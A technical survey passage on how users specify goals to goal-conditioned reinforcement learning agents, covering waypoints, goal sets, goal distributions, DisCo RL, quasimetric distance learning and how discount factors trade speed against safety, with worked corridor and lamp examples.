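In a representative run, the agent that saw only the current waypoint reached the second one too late to make the turn, and its estimate of future reward fell sharply to 0. The agents that see two goals train in a version of the environment where reaching each waypoint earns a reward and brings up the next, so a heading that makes the next waypoint unreachable has a lower value.

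The consequences were milder in two other environments. When the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, it could usually reach the destination seeing only one waypoint at a time, but it slowed down before each waypoint so that it could stop there. In a maze, it rolled a ball too fast, and the ball bounced off the walls.

The 2026 version of *A tale of two goals* examines how far ahead an agent should prepare. The agent that looked two waypoints ahead learned fastest or performed best in all four environments, with 50 training runs each. In theory, an ideal agent that knew the final destination should do at least as well, because it could prepare for the whole sequence. But a simulated humanoid reached 46% of its destinations when it looked two waypoints ahead, 18% when it looked three or four ahead, and none when it prepared for the final destination. This is probably because rewards from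 distant goals are hard to carry back through the learned values, and because final destinations vary more than nearby waypoints. Looking only two waypoints ahead could lose its advantage on a course where an early mistake matters much later. All the agents also relied on an expert planner.

A user could also avoid the problem by specifying the car's full state at each waypoint, but would then have to know which headings and speeds work. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) instead uses the waypoints only during training. Its agent learns to maximise its combined value for all the waypoints on the way to a destination, and at test time it needs only the destination. The paper compares this agent with one trained to act the same way for a distant goal as for one halfway there. In a simulated hopping task, the comparison agent jumped towards the goal and couldn't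 recover its balance, while the new agent completed the task.

### Equal members and free variables

A goal set treats all its members as equally good and everything outside it as equally bad. If a user values A at 1 and B at 0.8, the set {A, B} omits that difference. The agent still chooses correctly between x and y, because y is both better for the user and more likely to reach the set. But if there were a corridor that always led to B, the agent would prefer it to y, because it would reach the set 100% of the time instead of 95%. The user's expected value would then be 0.80 instead of 0.87.

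We can bound this loss if every member of the set is worth at least m, the best outcome is worth 1, and everything outside the set is worth 0. Let P be the highest probability of reaching the set. The agent's policy is worth at least mP and no policy is worth more than P, so the loss is at most (1 − m)P. In the example, the bound is 0.2 and the actual loss is 0.07. The bound is small when m is close to 1, so a set works well for a user who is nearly indifferent between its members.

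The user also has to decide which outcomes to include. Whether to include B depends on both its value and the odds in the corridors, so the user may still need to know how the environment works, as with a single target.

Free variables create another ambiguity, because the user may have left something out through indifference or by mistake. In *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), an agent gets a reward for collecting resources and then reaching a corner, but the reward doesn't account for the plants it may destroy on the way. Ordinary skills earned this reward at the expense of the intended task, which penalizes destroying plants. Skills trained to change particular variables with few side effects did well on the intended task, even though the agent never received the penalty. Such skills help users who forgot to mention the plants, but someone who doesn't care whether a chair moves might prefer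 a robot that pushes it aside to save time.

### Nested sets

A user can express a fallback with nested sets of acceptable goals, where each set contains the previous one. For example, a user might want a cup "on the shelf, failing that on the shelf or the table". This doesn't determine when the agent should settle for the wider set.

On a strict reading, the agent maximises the probability of A and considers B only when policies tie on A. It takes corridor x, since 60% is more than 55%, and ends up at the blockage 40% of the time. On another reading, the agent aims for A only if its chance of success is high enough, and otherwise aims for the wider set. If the user requires a 70% chance, neither corridor meets that threshold for A, so the agent takes y. The nested sets don't specify this threshold, so the user has to supply it.

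Adding the indicator rewards for the two sets gives a third result. Room A belongs to both sets and earns 2, while B earns 1, so corridor x scores 1.2 and y scores 1.5. Adding the rewards avoids a threshold, but it turns the order into a trade-off in which a large enough chance of reaching B outweighs a small drop in the chance of reaching A.

To apply a threshold, the agent has to estimate the probability of reaching each set and update the estimate during the run, in case the shelf turns out to be too high. A discounted value doesn't give this probability, because the value also depends on how soon the agent arrives.

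The agent should also keep its fallback reachable while it pursues its first choice. If a robot pushes the table away to get closer to the shelf and then finds the shelf too high, it can no longer put the cup on the table. This resembles the waypoint problem, and a similar remedy might work, in which the agent receives both sets as inputs and is trained to prefer routes to the first set that keep the second reachable.

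Masks provide some nested sets automatically. The states that match a cube's position and orientation form a subset of those that match its position alone, and hindsight relabelling can produce training examples for both. But giving credit for the wider set can hide what is lost when the agent misses the narrower one. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, encountered this in deterministic planning puzzles, where a goal is a list of facts that must be true. Removing facts from the list makes more states acceptable. When a run failed, their algorithm relabelled it with the largest part of the original goal that it had achieved. Agents trained this way solved 82.4% of 1,500 test problems, compared with 51.0% for agents trained on full final states. The method can't help when the goal has only one part. In a maze where the goal was a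 single location, 120 hours of training produced no successful runs.

In a puzzle about feeding children, some of whom can't eat gluten, a run could use up the gluten-free ingredients before every child had eaten. The algorithm counted such a run as a success for the smaller goal of feeding only the children who had eaten, so the agent had no training examples of how to avoid running out. The best model still solved all 100 test problems, but Ståhlberg and Geffner attribute this to choosing it from ten trained models by its score on separate validation problems.

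## Four meanings of a goal distribution

A goal set can't represent that a user values room A at 1 and room B at 0.8. The user can instead give each goal a weight. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives weights of 5/9 for A and 4/9 for B. A set of weights over target states is a goal distribution.

Researchers have used goal distributions to give agents at least four different instructions, so the same weights can send a robot down different corridors depending on which instruction is meant. In the formulas below, w(g) is the weight of goal g, P_π(s) is the probability that a run with policy π ends in state s, and π_g is the best policy for reaching g.

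| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Draw a goal and reach it | With probability w(g), follow π_g |
| Maximise the weighted chance of reaching the goals | Choose π to maximise Σ w(g) P_π(g) |
| Maximise log-likelihood | Choose π to maximise Σ P_π(s) log w(s) |
| Match the distribution | Choose π to minimise D(P_π, w), a measure of how far P_π is from w |

These formulas score only the final state, which is all that matters in the corridors. For an agent that keeps moving, P_π becomes its occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1.

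### Drawing a goal

Goal distributions are a standard part of training goal-conditioned agents. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026), the training objective is the policy's discounted reward, averaged over many goals drawn from a distribution p(g). *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) uses the same setup to maximise the probability of reaching the drawn goal.

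The agent knows the goal before it acts, so the weights don't affect how it should pursue that goal. As *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* points out, changing the goal distribution doesn't change the value of each goal. The weights may still affect an imperfect agent, which will probably do better on the goals it practised most.

In the two-corridor example, an agent that draws its goal gets A five times in nine. It then takes corridor x, which is worth 0.60 to the user. Otherwise it gets B and takes y, which is worth 0.87. The average is

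5/9 × 0.60 + 4/9 × 0.87 = 0.72.

An agent that maximises the weighted chance takes y every time, which gives a value of 0.87. Drawing a goal mixes several policies, and a mixture can't be worth more than the best policy in it. A user who wants the most valuable outcome therefore gains nothing from drawing. Drawing suits a user who wants variety or whose goal changes from run to run, such as the operator of a delivery robot that gets a new address for each parcel.

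### Weighted chances and log-likelihood

Under log-likelihood, any corridor that can lead to an outcome with a weight of 0 scores minus infinity, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Both corridors sometimes end at the blockage, which has a weight of 0, so the agent can't choose between them. Suppose the designers avoid this by giving the blockage a small floor weight of 0.01. (The weights now add up to 1.01, but rescaling them would lower every corridor's score by the same 0.01.) Suppose a new corridor, v, leads to A 90% of the time and to the blockage otherwise.

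| Corridor | Ends at A | Ends at B | Blocked | Weighted sum | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | −2.19 |
| y | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.87 | −0.88 |
| v | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 | −0.99 |

The weighted sum favours v, while log-likelihood favours y. This is because A and B have similar logarithms, and the blockage has a much lower one. If we rescale the logarithms so that A scores 1 and the blockage scores 0, B scores 0.94 instead of 0.8. Log-likelihood therefore makes the agent more willing to accept B in exchange for a smaller chance of a blockage.

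The floor, which designers may think of as a technical detail, determines the size of the effect and which corridor the agent takes. As the floor approaches 0, B's rescaled score approaches 1, and the agent ends up maximising its chance of reaching either room, as if the user had specified the set {A, B}. With a floor above about 0.093, the agent takes v.

### Matching the distribution

When an agent has to match the distribution, the weights act as quotas. Suppose there are two more corridors, one that always leads to A and one that always leads to B, so the floor is no longer necessary. An agent that maximises the weighted chance or the log-likelihood always goes to A, while an agent that matches the distribution still goes to B four times in nine. This lowers its average value to the user from 1 to 0.91. If the blockage keeps its floor weight, an exact match also requires about one run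 in 100 to end at the blockage.

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) show in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* that if an agent can reach every goal perfectly and stay there, matching a target distribution reduces to drawing goals from it, so both give the same state frequencies.

A common measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P_π ‖ w) = Σ P_π(s) log( P_π(s) / w(s) ),

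which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Minimising it is the same as maximising the log-likelihood plus the entropy of P_π, which measures how spread out the outcomes are. Without the entropy term, as Lee and colleagues note, the agent heads for the most heavily weighted state. Among corridors x, y and v, matching selects y, with a divergence of 0.03 compared with 0.66 for v.

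An ordinary reward function can't require a 5:4 split between the rooms, because at least one of its optimal policies always takes the same action in the same state. Lee and colleagues instead use the reward log w(s) − log P_π(s), which is high in states the agent visits too rarely and low in states it visits too often. Since this reward changes with the policy, matching is a general utility, and a single reward embedding can't express it. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how often past policies visited each state and training a new policy on the resulting reward. The finished agent picks one of its past policies at random for each run. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to keep a block on the left half of a table more often than on the right. The agent was about half as far from the target distribution as a standard learner, but no method matched the target exactly.

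Matching can be useful when the agent doesn't know where its goal is. Suppose a package is in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, and the robot can check one room per run. A robot that always goes to A will never find a package in B. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for such problems by minimising an upper bound on the expected number of runs. Under this rule, the agent visits each place in proportion to the square root of the probability that the goal is there. The robot therefore checks A in 75% of runs and B in 25%. It needs 1.6 runs on average to find the package, compared with 2 if it visits the rooms in proportion to the probabilities themselves. However, a robot that remembers which room it has already checked needs only 1.1.

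*Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) describes several uses of matching a target distribution. A uniform target encourages exploration, an expert's data gives a target for imitation, and a designer can sketch a target by hand. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) notes that the target needn't be achievable by any policy, which makes sketching easier, and that different policies can visit the same states equally often. For example, a robot that patrols a square clockwise and one that patrols it anticlockwise both spend a quarter of their time on each side.

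If no policy can match the target exactly, the result depends on how the mismatch is measured. In *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, Conkey and Hermans (2020) gave a simulated car a goal distribution with two peaks, while the distribution of the car's predicted position had only one. The plan led to one of the goal peaks when they weighted the mismatch by the predicted position, and ended between the peaks when they weighted it by the goal distribution. They consider reaching a single peak preferable for most planning problems, but suggest that the position in between may suit surveillance, where a robot has to stay near several targets at once.

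Conkey and Hermans also compared matching, log-likelihood and drawn goals in a task where the planner rolls a ball towards a bell-shaped goal distribution. An ice-like patch on the ground makes the ball's motion more random. They ran each type of plan 500 times and measured how far the final positions were from the goal distribution.

| Plan | What the ball does | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Match the distribution | Passes close to the patch, which spreads out the final positions | 0.796 |
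| Maximise log-likelihood | Avoids the patch and stops close to the centre | 2.272 |
| Draw 50 goals and plan for each | Avoids the patch and stops near the various goals | 0.770 |
| Draw 50 goals but ignore the randomness | Takes no account of the patch | 1.388 |

Someone who meant the distribution as a tolerance around the centre would want the log-likelihood plan, even though it scores worst on matching. The plan that matches the distribution makes the ball less accurate by design.

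KL divergence is of little use when all the weight is on one goal, because every other state then has a weight of 0. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If distance means the expected number of steps, this is the average distance to the goal from the states the agent visits. The paper shows that minimising it produces a policy that reaches the goal in as few expected steps as possible, so matching a distribution with a single goal produces ordinary goal-reaching.

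### Adding up values counts runs twice

Many goal-conditioned agents learn a value for each goal, but a designer who adds these values to estimate the weighted chance can overestimate it. As with goal sets, the sum can count the same run more than once. Each corridor would score Σ w(g) max_π P_π(g), which uses the best policy for each goal separately. The robot can follow only one policy, so the correct score is max_π Σ w(g) P_π(g). The sum of separate maxima is never lower than this, and the two are equal only if one policy is best for every goal with a positive weight.

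Suppose corridor u leads to a fork 70% of the time and to the blockage otherwise. From the fork, the robot can go to A or B, but not both. With the user's values of 1 and 0.8, the separate maxima add up to

0.70 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 1.26.

This is more than the user would get from reaching A every time. The best policy through u turns towards A and is worth only 0.70, while v is worth 0.90. An agent that adds up the values therefore loses 0.20 by preferring u.

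The agent may do even worse if it repeats the calculation at every step. Suppose it can wait at the fork, each room is one step away, and a room's score is multiplied by 0.9 for every step before arrival. Turning towards A scores 0.90 and gives up B. Waiting for one step keeps both rooms within reach, so it scores 0.81 for A and 0.8 × 0.81 for B, or 1.46 in total. The agent waits, and because the calculation is the same at the next step, it waits forever.

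### Adding embeddings and averaging goals

Touati and Ollivier note that the optimal Q-function for two goals is not a linear combination of the Q-functions for each goal. An FB agent can nevertheless combine goals by addition, because it adds them before it selects a policy. The embedding of a weighted goal reward is

z = Σ w(g) ρ(g) B(g),

which is the weighted sum of the individual goals' embeddings. An exact agent then scores each action by

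F(s, a, z)ᵀz = Σ w(g) M(s, a, g),

where M is the occupancy measure of the single policy π_z. Every term in the sum assumes the same behaviour, so a run that turns towards A at the fork gets no credit for B.

To test this, Touati and Ollivier set z = B(g₀) + B(g₁) for two equally rewarding positions, and the agent went to the nearer one. In another test, the agent had to choose between a small reward close by and a larger one further away. They showed example trajectories but did not measure success rates, so the tests show that addition can work but not how reliably.

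A low dimension d can blur the weights. In a small maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped next to its goal, because the representation spread the reward over neighbouring positions. The blurring was much weaker with d = 75. Touati and Ollivier expect the representation to capture broad spatial patterns before local detail, so it would probably preserve a difference in weight between two distant rooms better than one between two neighbouring squares.

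A goal-conditioned policy network also takes its target as a vector, so a user might try to average the vectors for A and B. But the network treats the average as a third target. If A is at the start of a nine-metre hallway and B is at the end, weights of 5/9 and 4/9 produce a target 4 metres along, which may be inside a wall. If the input is a learned code instead of a position, the average might not correspond to any state. Training on single targets doesn't teach the network to trade off A against B when given their average.

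Averaging causes a related problem in agents that propose their own intermediate targets. *NFTR* (Bao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies HIQL, whose upper level proposes a subgoal for its lower level to pursue. HIQL represents the possible subgoals with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with one peak. When the Gaussian's spread is fixed, fitting it amounts to weighted least squares, which gives a weighted average. *NFTR* therefore proves that if the good subgoals form several clusters, the peak is at a weighted average of the clusters' centres. If two routes pass on either side of a wall, this average can be inside the wall, especially when the clusters have similar weights.

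Replacing the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a network that can represent several peaks, raised the success rate in a maze with random teleports from 11.7% to 48.8%, averaged over eight training runs. The gains on four other maze tasks ranged from 8.9 to 27.3 percentage points. These results are consistent with the theorem, although a more flexible distribution could also help in other ways. The experiments concern subgoals that an agent produces, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when a user averages the agent's inputs.

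### DisCo RL

In 2021, Nasiriany and colleagues trained policies that take a goal distribution as input. Their method, DisCo RL (distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning), uses the log-likelihood instruction, in which the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of log p(sₜ), where p is the goal distribution. Because ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise this sum, they distinguish it from matching.

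They point out that a goal distribution can represent any reward that depends on the state. Given a reward r(s), let p(s) be proportional to exp(r(s)). Then log p(s) equals r(s) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't change which policy is best. This assumes that exp(r(s)) has a finite total over all states, and that the agent can't end a run early to avoid a negative reward at each step.

In the corridor example, rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 give weights of 46% for A, 37% for B and 17% for the blockage. An agent that maximises log-likelihood with these weights correctly takes corridor v. The blockage can have a weight of 17% even though the user wants to avoid it, because under this instruction only the differences between the logarithms of the weights matter. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes the weights to 88%, 12% and 0.004% but leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent told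 to match the distribution, however, would treat the two sets of weights as very different requests.

A policy network can't take an arbitrary distribution as its input, so Nasiriany and colleagues used three families that a short list of numbers can describe:

- A Gaussian has a mean and a covariance matrix. The matrix can give some variables little weight and can relate variables to each other. For the packing task, it can penalise the distance between an item and the box without specifying where either should be.
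- A mixture of four Gaussians can represent several acceptable places. A single Gaussian can't, because it has only one peak.
- For images, a separate network compresses each picture into a few numbers, and the goal distribution is a Gaussian over those numbers.

Choosing a family limits the rewards that the user can express, but a smaller family is easier to learn. The user doesn't have to write down the parameters; Nasiriany and colleagues fitted them to 30 to 50 examples of successful states. But the weights of a fitted mixture reflect how often each place appears in the examples, which may not match how much the user values it.

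They tested each family on a different simulated task. With a Gaussian, a robot arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. With a mixture, an agent had to move an object to any one of four places. With the image model, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed position despite visual distractions. In learning curves averaged over five training runs, DisCo RL often matched a learner given the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, which trains a classifier on the same examples and uses the classifier's output as a reward. VICE often failed to learn, possibly because its developers designed it for hundreds or thousands of examples.

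In another set of experiments, Nasiriany and colleagues divided long tasks into parts, such as putting four blocks in a box one at a time or attaching three shelves to a pole. For each part, they collected pairs of states, one in which that part was complete and one showing the finished task. They used these pairs to predict a goal distribution for each part from a new final arrangement. The policy completed more parts than VICE or a goal-conditioned agent that pursued the final arrangement directly, including for arrangements it had not seen during training. But the goal-conditioned agent didn't have the information about the parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using distributions. The agents also trained on distributions derived from examples of their tasks, whereas a zero-shot agent has to prepare without such examples.

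Conkey and Hermans consider DisCo RL's distribution families a limited class. Their planner also accepts uniform regions and classifiers that estimate whether a state satisfies the goal, but it needs a model of the dynamics and must plan each task separately. FB, also from 2021, encodes the reward directly, so it doesn't require choosing a family.

Goal-reaching agents still usually take a single target as input. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the raw target with its direction and distance from the agent in a learned representation. This improved the final success rate on seven of nine navigation and manipulation tasks, but the user still specifies one goal. Averaging the new inputs for several goals would probably not express a goal distribution, since opposite directions could cancel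 out.

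## Path costs: trading speed against safety

The weights in a goal distribution say where a user would like the agent to end up, but many users also care what happens on the way. Suppose a robot has two routes to the same room. Route 1 takes 10 steps, and on 5% of runs the robot knocks over a lamp. Route 2 takes 14 steps and avoids the lamp. The robot always arrives. The user can compare the routes by

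cost = steps + k × probability of an accident,

where k is the number of extra steps they would accept to prevent one certain accident. Route 1 costs 10 + 0.05k and route 2 costs 14, so route 2 is better when k is above 80. Someone with a cheap lamp might have a k of 20, and someone with an antique might have a k of 1,000.

Designers can easily include accidents in the cost that an agent learns to minimise, but letting the user choose k after pretraining is harder.

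### Quasimetric reinforcement learning

Let d*(s, g) be the lowest total cost of getting from state s to target g. Travelling through some other state w is one way to reach g, so the best route can't cost more than the best route through w:

d*(s, g) ≤ d*(s, w) + d*(w, g).

This is the triangle inequality. A quasimetric is a function that obeys it, is never negative, and is 0 from any state to itself. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction, as when a robot can drop off a ledge but can't climb back. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that no symmetric distance, such as the straight-line distance between two learned codes, can exactly represent travel times that differ by direction.

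*A space of goals* (2021) argued that optimal goal-reaching costs form a quasimetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved the converse, that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs of some environment. Given a quasimetric d, they constructed an environment where the agent can jump from any state s to any state s′ at a cost of d(s, s′). By the triangle inequality, a series of jumps never costs less than the direct jump, so the optimal cost is d. An agent that can represent every quasimetric can therefore represent the optimal costs for any k, but each k may need a different quasimetric.

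The inequality may fail for policies that aren't optimal. For example, an agent might go from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3, when given those targets, but stay in state 1 when its target is state 3. The two short trips cost 1 each, but going from state 1 to state 3 has infinite cost.

Wang and colleagues' method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), learns optimal costs directly from recorded transitions. It trains a network that can only represent quasimetrics to

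maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ the cost of the transition, for every transition in the data.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. If each transition in the lamp example costs 1, the constraints along route 1 limit the distance to the room to 10, and those along route 2 limit it to 14. The distance must satisfy both limits, so maximising it gives 10, the length of the shorter route.

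If the method can choose among all quasimetrics and the data has enough coverage, it recovers the true cost d* exactly. Wang and colleagues also prove an approximate version for networks that can represent any quasimetric closely. If the constraint lets the learned distance exceed each transition's cost by up to a small ε, the learned distance is within √ε of (1 + ε) times the true cost for most pairs of states. They derive the method for deterministic environments.

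The first test of QRL used MountainCar, where an agent drives a car up a hill and gravity makes travel depend strongly on direction. With training data from random actions, QRL scored 85.6 out of 100 on nine target states, compared with 22.1 for ordinary Q-learning with hindsight relabelling and 73.3 for QRL with a symmetric distance. Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored 85.5, so the shape of the network mattered more than the new objective on this task. But on harder tasks with a simulated robot arm, Q-learning with quasimetrics was among the weakest methods, while QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the practice that the next-best method needed. All these scores measure how quickly or reliably the agent reaches its target, not what happens along the way.

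### Later work on learned distances

Researchers have since improved the networks, the training signals and the constraints. A year before QRL, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, had built the triangle inequality into a network by adding a symmetric and an asymmetric part:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + maxᵢ max(hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y), 0),

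where φ and h are learned functions. They prove that this form can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact space. In a small test, an agent could move freely in one part of a square but couldn't move downwards in the rest. The symmetric part alone couldn't represent the resulting distances well. Across 12 standard tasks, the full network learned from less experience than other designs.

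Liu and colleagues prove the triangle inequality for agents that receive discounted rewards and keep acting after they arrive. Their agent receives 0 at the target and −1 elsewhere, which gives it little guidance at first. Valieva and Banerjee (2024), in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, add a reward for progress, based on an estimate of how far the agent is from its target. They prove that the inequality still holds if this estimate never exceeds the true number of steps. The extra rewards improved learning on 4 of the 12 tasks and harmed none. Over a run, the extra rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state and first action, so they don't change how many steps an accident is worth.

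Valieva and Banerjee also prove that a suboptimal policy obeys the inequality if, for some positive amount c, its shortfall lies between c and 2c for every start and target. This condition is demanding because it excludes any policy that is optimal for even one target.

Other work constrains how steeply the distance can change between states. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this constraint at many states, including some between the recorded transitions. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, object that the constraint assumes the agent can move equally fast in every direction. A car can't drive sideways, but it can shift slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. Yamada and colleagues estimate from data which movements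 are possible over a short period, and require that the fastest possible decrease in distance equal the time taken. On the OGBench robot tasks, their method mostly achieved higher success rates than both QRL and the 2025 method. They still assume a deterministic environment and a cost of 1 per step, so the agent gets a better estimate of travel time but can't adapt it to the user's k.

### One distance has one cost structure

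In the lamp example, a distance trained only on steps is 10, and the agent always takes route 1. The distance would still be 10 if the risk on route 1 were zero or 50%, so no calculation can recover the effect of k from the distance alone.

Including accidents in training doesn't remove this limit. A distance trained with k = 100 is 14, and the agent takes route 2. A user with k = 20 would prefer route 1, which costs 11, but the number 14 isn't enough to work that out. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* defines the optimal distance for a general cost function of state and action, so designers have many options, but they have to choose one cost function before they train the distance.

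Designers might instead train one distance for steps and another for accidents, then let the user combine them. In the example, the fewest steps are 10 and the lowest risk is 0, so the combined cost is 10 for every k, even though no route has both 10 steps and zero risk. Each minimum assumes a different policy, as do the values of separate goals in a goal distribution.

Knowing the full costs of the fastest and safest routes isn't enough either. Suppose route 3 takes 12 steps with a 1% risk. It is the best choice for any k between 50 and 200, although it is neither the fastest nor the safest. To find it, the agent needs to minimise the combined cost of steps and risk, rather than minimise each separately and then combine the results.

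An exact FB agent can trade speed against safety if the state shows when an accident has happened, because the user can then penalize accidents in the reward.

### The discount as an exchange rate

Some agents never receive an explicit penalty for time or failure, but still have a fixed trade-off between them. If a run ends on arrival, the value of a policy is often the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps to the target and failed runs count as 0. A route of n steps that succeeds with probability p therefore has value pγⁿ.

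Suppose a fast route takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a slow route takes 20 and always succeeds.

| Discount factor γ | Value of fast route | Value of slow route | Extra steps worth taking to avoid a 10% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.539 | 0.358 | 2.1 |
| 0.9895 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 10.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.980 | 105.3 |

The last column, log(0.9)/log(γ), is the number of extra steps the agent would accept to avoid the risk. With γ = 0.95, this is about two, so the agent takes the fast route. With γ = 0.99, it is more than ten, so the agent takes the slow route. The agent switches at γ¹⁰ = 0.9, or γ of about 0.9895. Designers may choose γ to make training work well, without realising that it also determines how much delay the agent will accept to avoid failure.

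We can read the discount factor γ as the probability that a run continues after each step, as in the conversion of rewards into a single target. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that maximising the discounted value of reaching a goal amounts to maximising the chance of reaching it before a random deadline. Discounting therefore acts like a constant risk that the run will end. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant risk can be inaccurate when the danger depends on the state or action. A robot is in more danger beside a staircase than in an empty hallway, but γ penalises a step in either place equally.

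Designers could set γ close to 1 to make the agent more careful. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with finitely many policies to choose from, a γ sufficiently close to 1 makes the agent maximise its chance of success first and then minimise the length of successful runs. How close γ must be depends on the environment. If the fast route succeeded 99% of the time instead of 90%, γ would have to exceed about 0.9990 before the agent took the slow one. With γ close enough to 1, the agent won't accept a lower chance of success to finish faster, even if the user would prefer that.

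*C-Learning* (2020) describes an agent that takes γ as an input, which would let the user change the trade-off without retraining. The paper argues for a time limit instead, because people usually find it easier to interpret. With a limit of 15 steps, the fast route has a 90% chance of success and the slow one has none. With a limit of 25, the slow route is better. Neither input solves the lamp problem, because knocking over the lamp doesn't affect the robot's chance of reaching the room.

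A discounted value also gives limited information about reliability. *SUN* (2026) proves that if a run ends on arrival, the chance of arriving within n steps is at least V − γⁿ⁺¹, where V is the discounted value. For the slow route with γ = 0.99, V is 0.818, so the bound guarantees only a 46% chance of arriving within 100 steps, although the agent always arrives within 20.

### Stochastic dynamics

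Routes can be ranked by arrival time, discounted value or the chance of meeting a deadline. These measures lead to closely related choices in a deterministic environment, but they can favour different routes when outcomes depend on chance.

If there is any chance that the robot never arrives, the expected number of steps is infinite, whether that chance is 10% or one in a million. A user who minimises expected steps would therefore choose any route that is certain to arrive, however long, over the fast route in the table. If every route might fail, the expected number of steps is infinite for all of them and the user can't rank them.

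Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, propose two solutions. The first is a finite penalty D for getting stuck. They give the example of someone who has a concert ticket and can either hire an expensive jet or take a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight makes sense. In the table's example, if the robot fails only at the end of the fast route, that route has an expected cost of 10 + 0.1D and the slow route has a cost of 20, so the robot should take the slow route when D is above 100. The second solution, for dangers such as dying on Mount Everest, is to maximise the chance of success and compare costs only among policies that are equally likely to succeed. Success then has strict priority, and no reduction in cost can justify a lower chance of it.

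If being stuck carries a finite penalty D, trying to reach the goal can cost more on average than being stuck, even when success is possible. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1), succeeds with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. Trying it costs D + ε on average, which is more than D. Kolobov and colleagues therefore allow the agent to give up and incur the penalty D whenever its expected cost would otherwise be at least D. For a pretrained agent, D is another preference that designers must either fix or leave as an input.

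*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* studies an alternative that trades off cost against the chance of success, without always maximising that chance first. The best policies for this trade-off can depend on what has already happened in the run, such as how much cost the agent has accumulated. A goal-conditioned policy whose only inputs are the current state and target can't take this history into account.

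Chance causes a different problem for QRL. Optimal expected costs still obey the triangle inequality, because the expected costs of two consecutive trips add up. But QRL constrains its learned distance as though the agent could repeat every recorded transition at will. If a robot once jumped across a gap that it usually falls into, that jump limits the learned distance just as much as a reliable step would. The learned distance can then be much shorter than the true expected cost.

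Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, instead define a distance from discounted occupancy. If the agent can stay at g once it arrives, their distance is

d(s, g) = −log V*(s, g),

where V* is the highest average of γᵀ that any policy achieves. Going through w first is one way to reach g, so V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) · V*(w, g), and taking logarithms gives the triangle inequality even when outcomes depend on chance. If the agent can't stay at g, Myers and colleagues add a correction for how often it can return. When arrival is certain at a fixed time, the distance is proportional to the number of steps.

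The discount factor γ determines how many steps a given risk of failure adds to this distance. Dividing the distance by −log γ converts it to steps. With γ = 0.99, the fast route comes to 20.5 steps and the slow one to 20. With γ = 0.95, the fast route comes to 12.1 steps and the slow one is still 20. The triangle inequality holds for both values of γ, but it doesn't determine which trade-off between speed and safety the user wants.

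### Waypoints

In the lamp example, a user who knows that route 2 is safer could name a waypoint w along it. A step-based quasimetric gives the price of this detour:

d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g) = 14 − 10 = 4 steps.

The user can compare this distance with how much they care about the lamp, but it doesn't measure how much risk the detour avoids. They need another source for that. The agent also takes the fastest route between waypoints, so it could still pass the lamp on the way to w. The user may have to add waypoints until every leg is safe, and fixed waypoints don't change if chance puts the robot somewhere unexpected.

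Having the agent choose its own waypoints doesn't necessarily make its path safer. *DISCOVER* (2025) uses the triangle inequality to select intermediate goals that are likely to lie on a short path to the final target. This can help the agent learn to reach a distant target, but when distance is measured in steps, the short path is route 1, so the method still favors speed.

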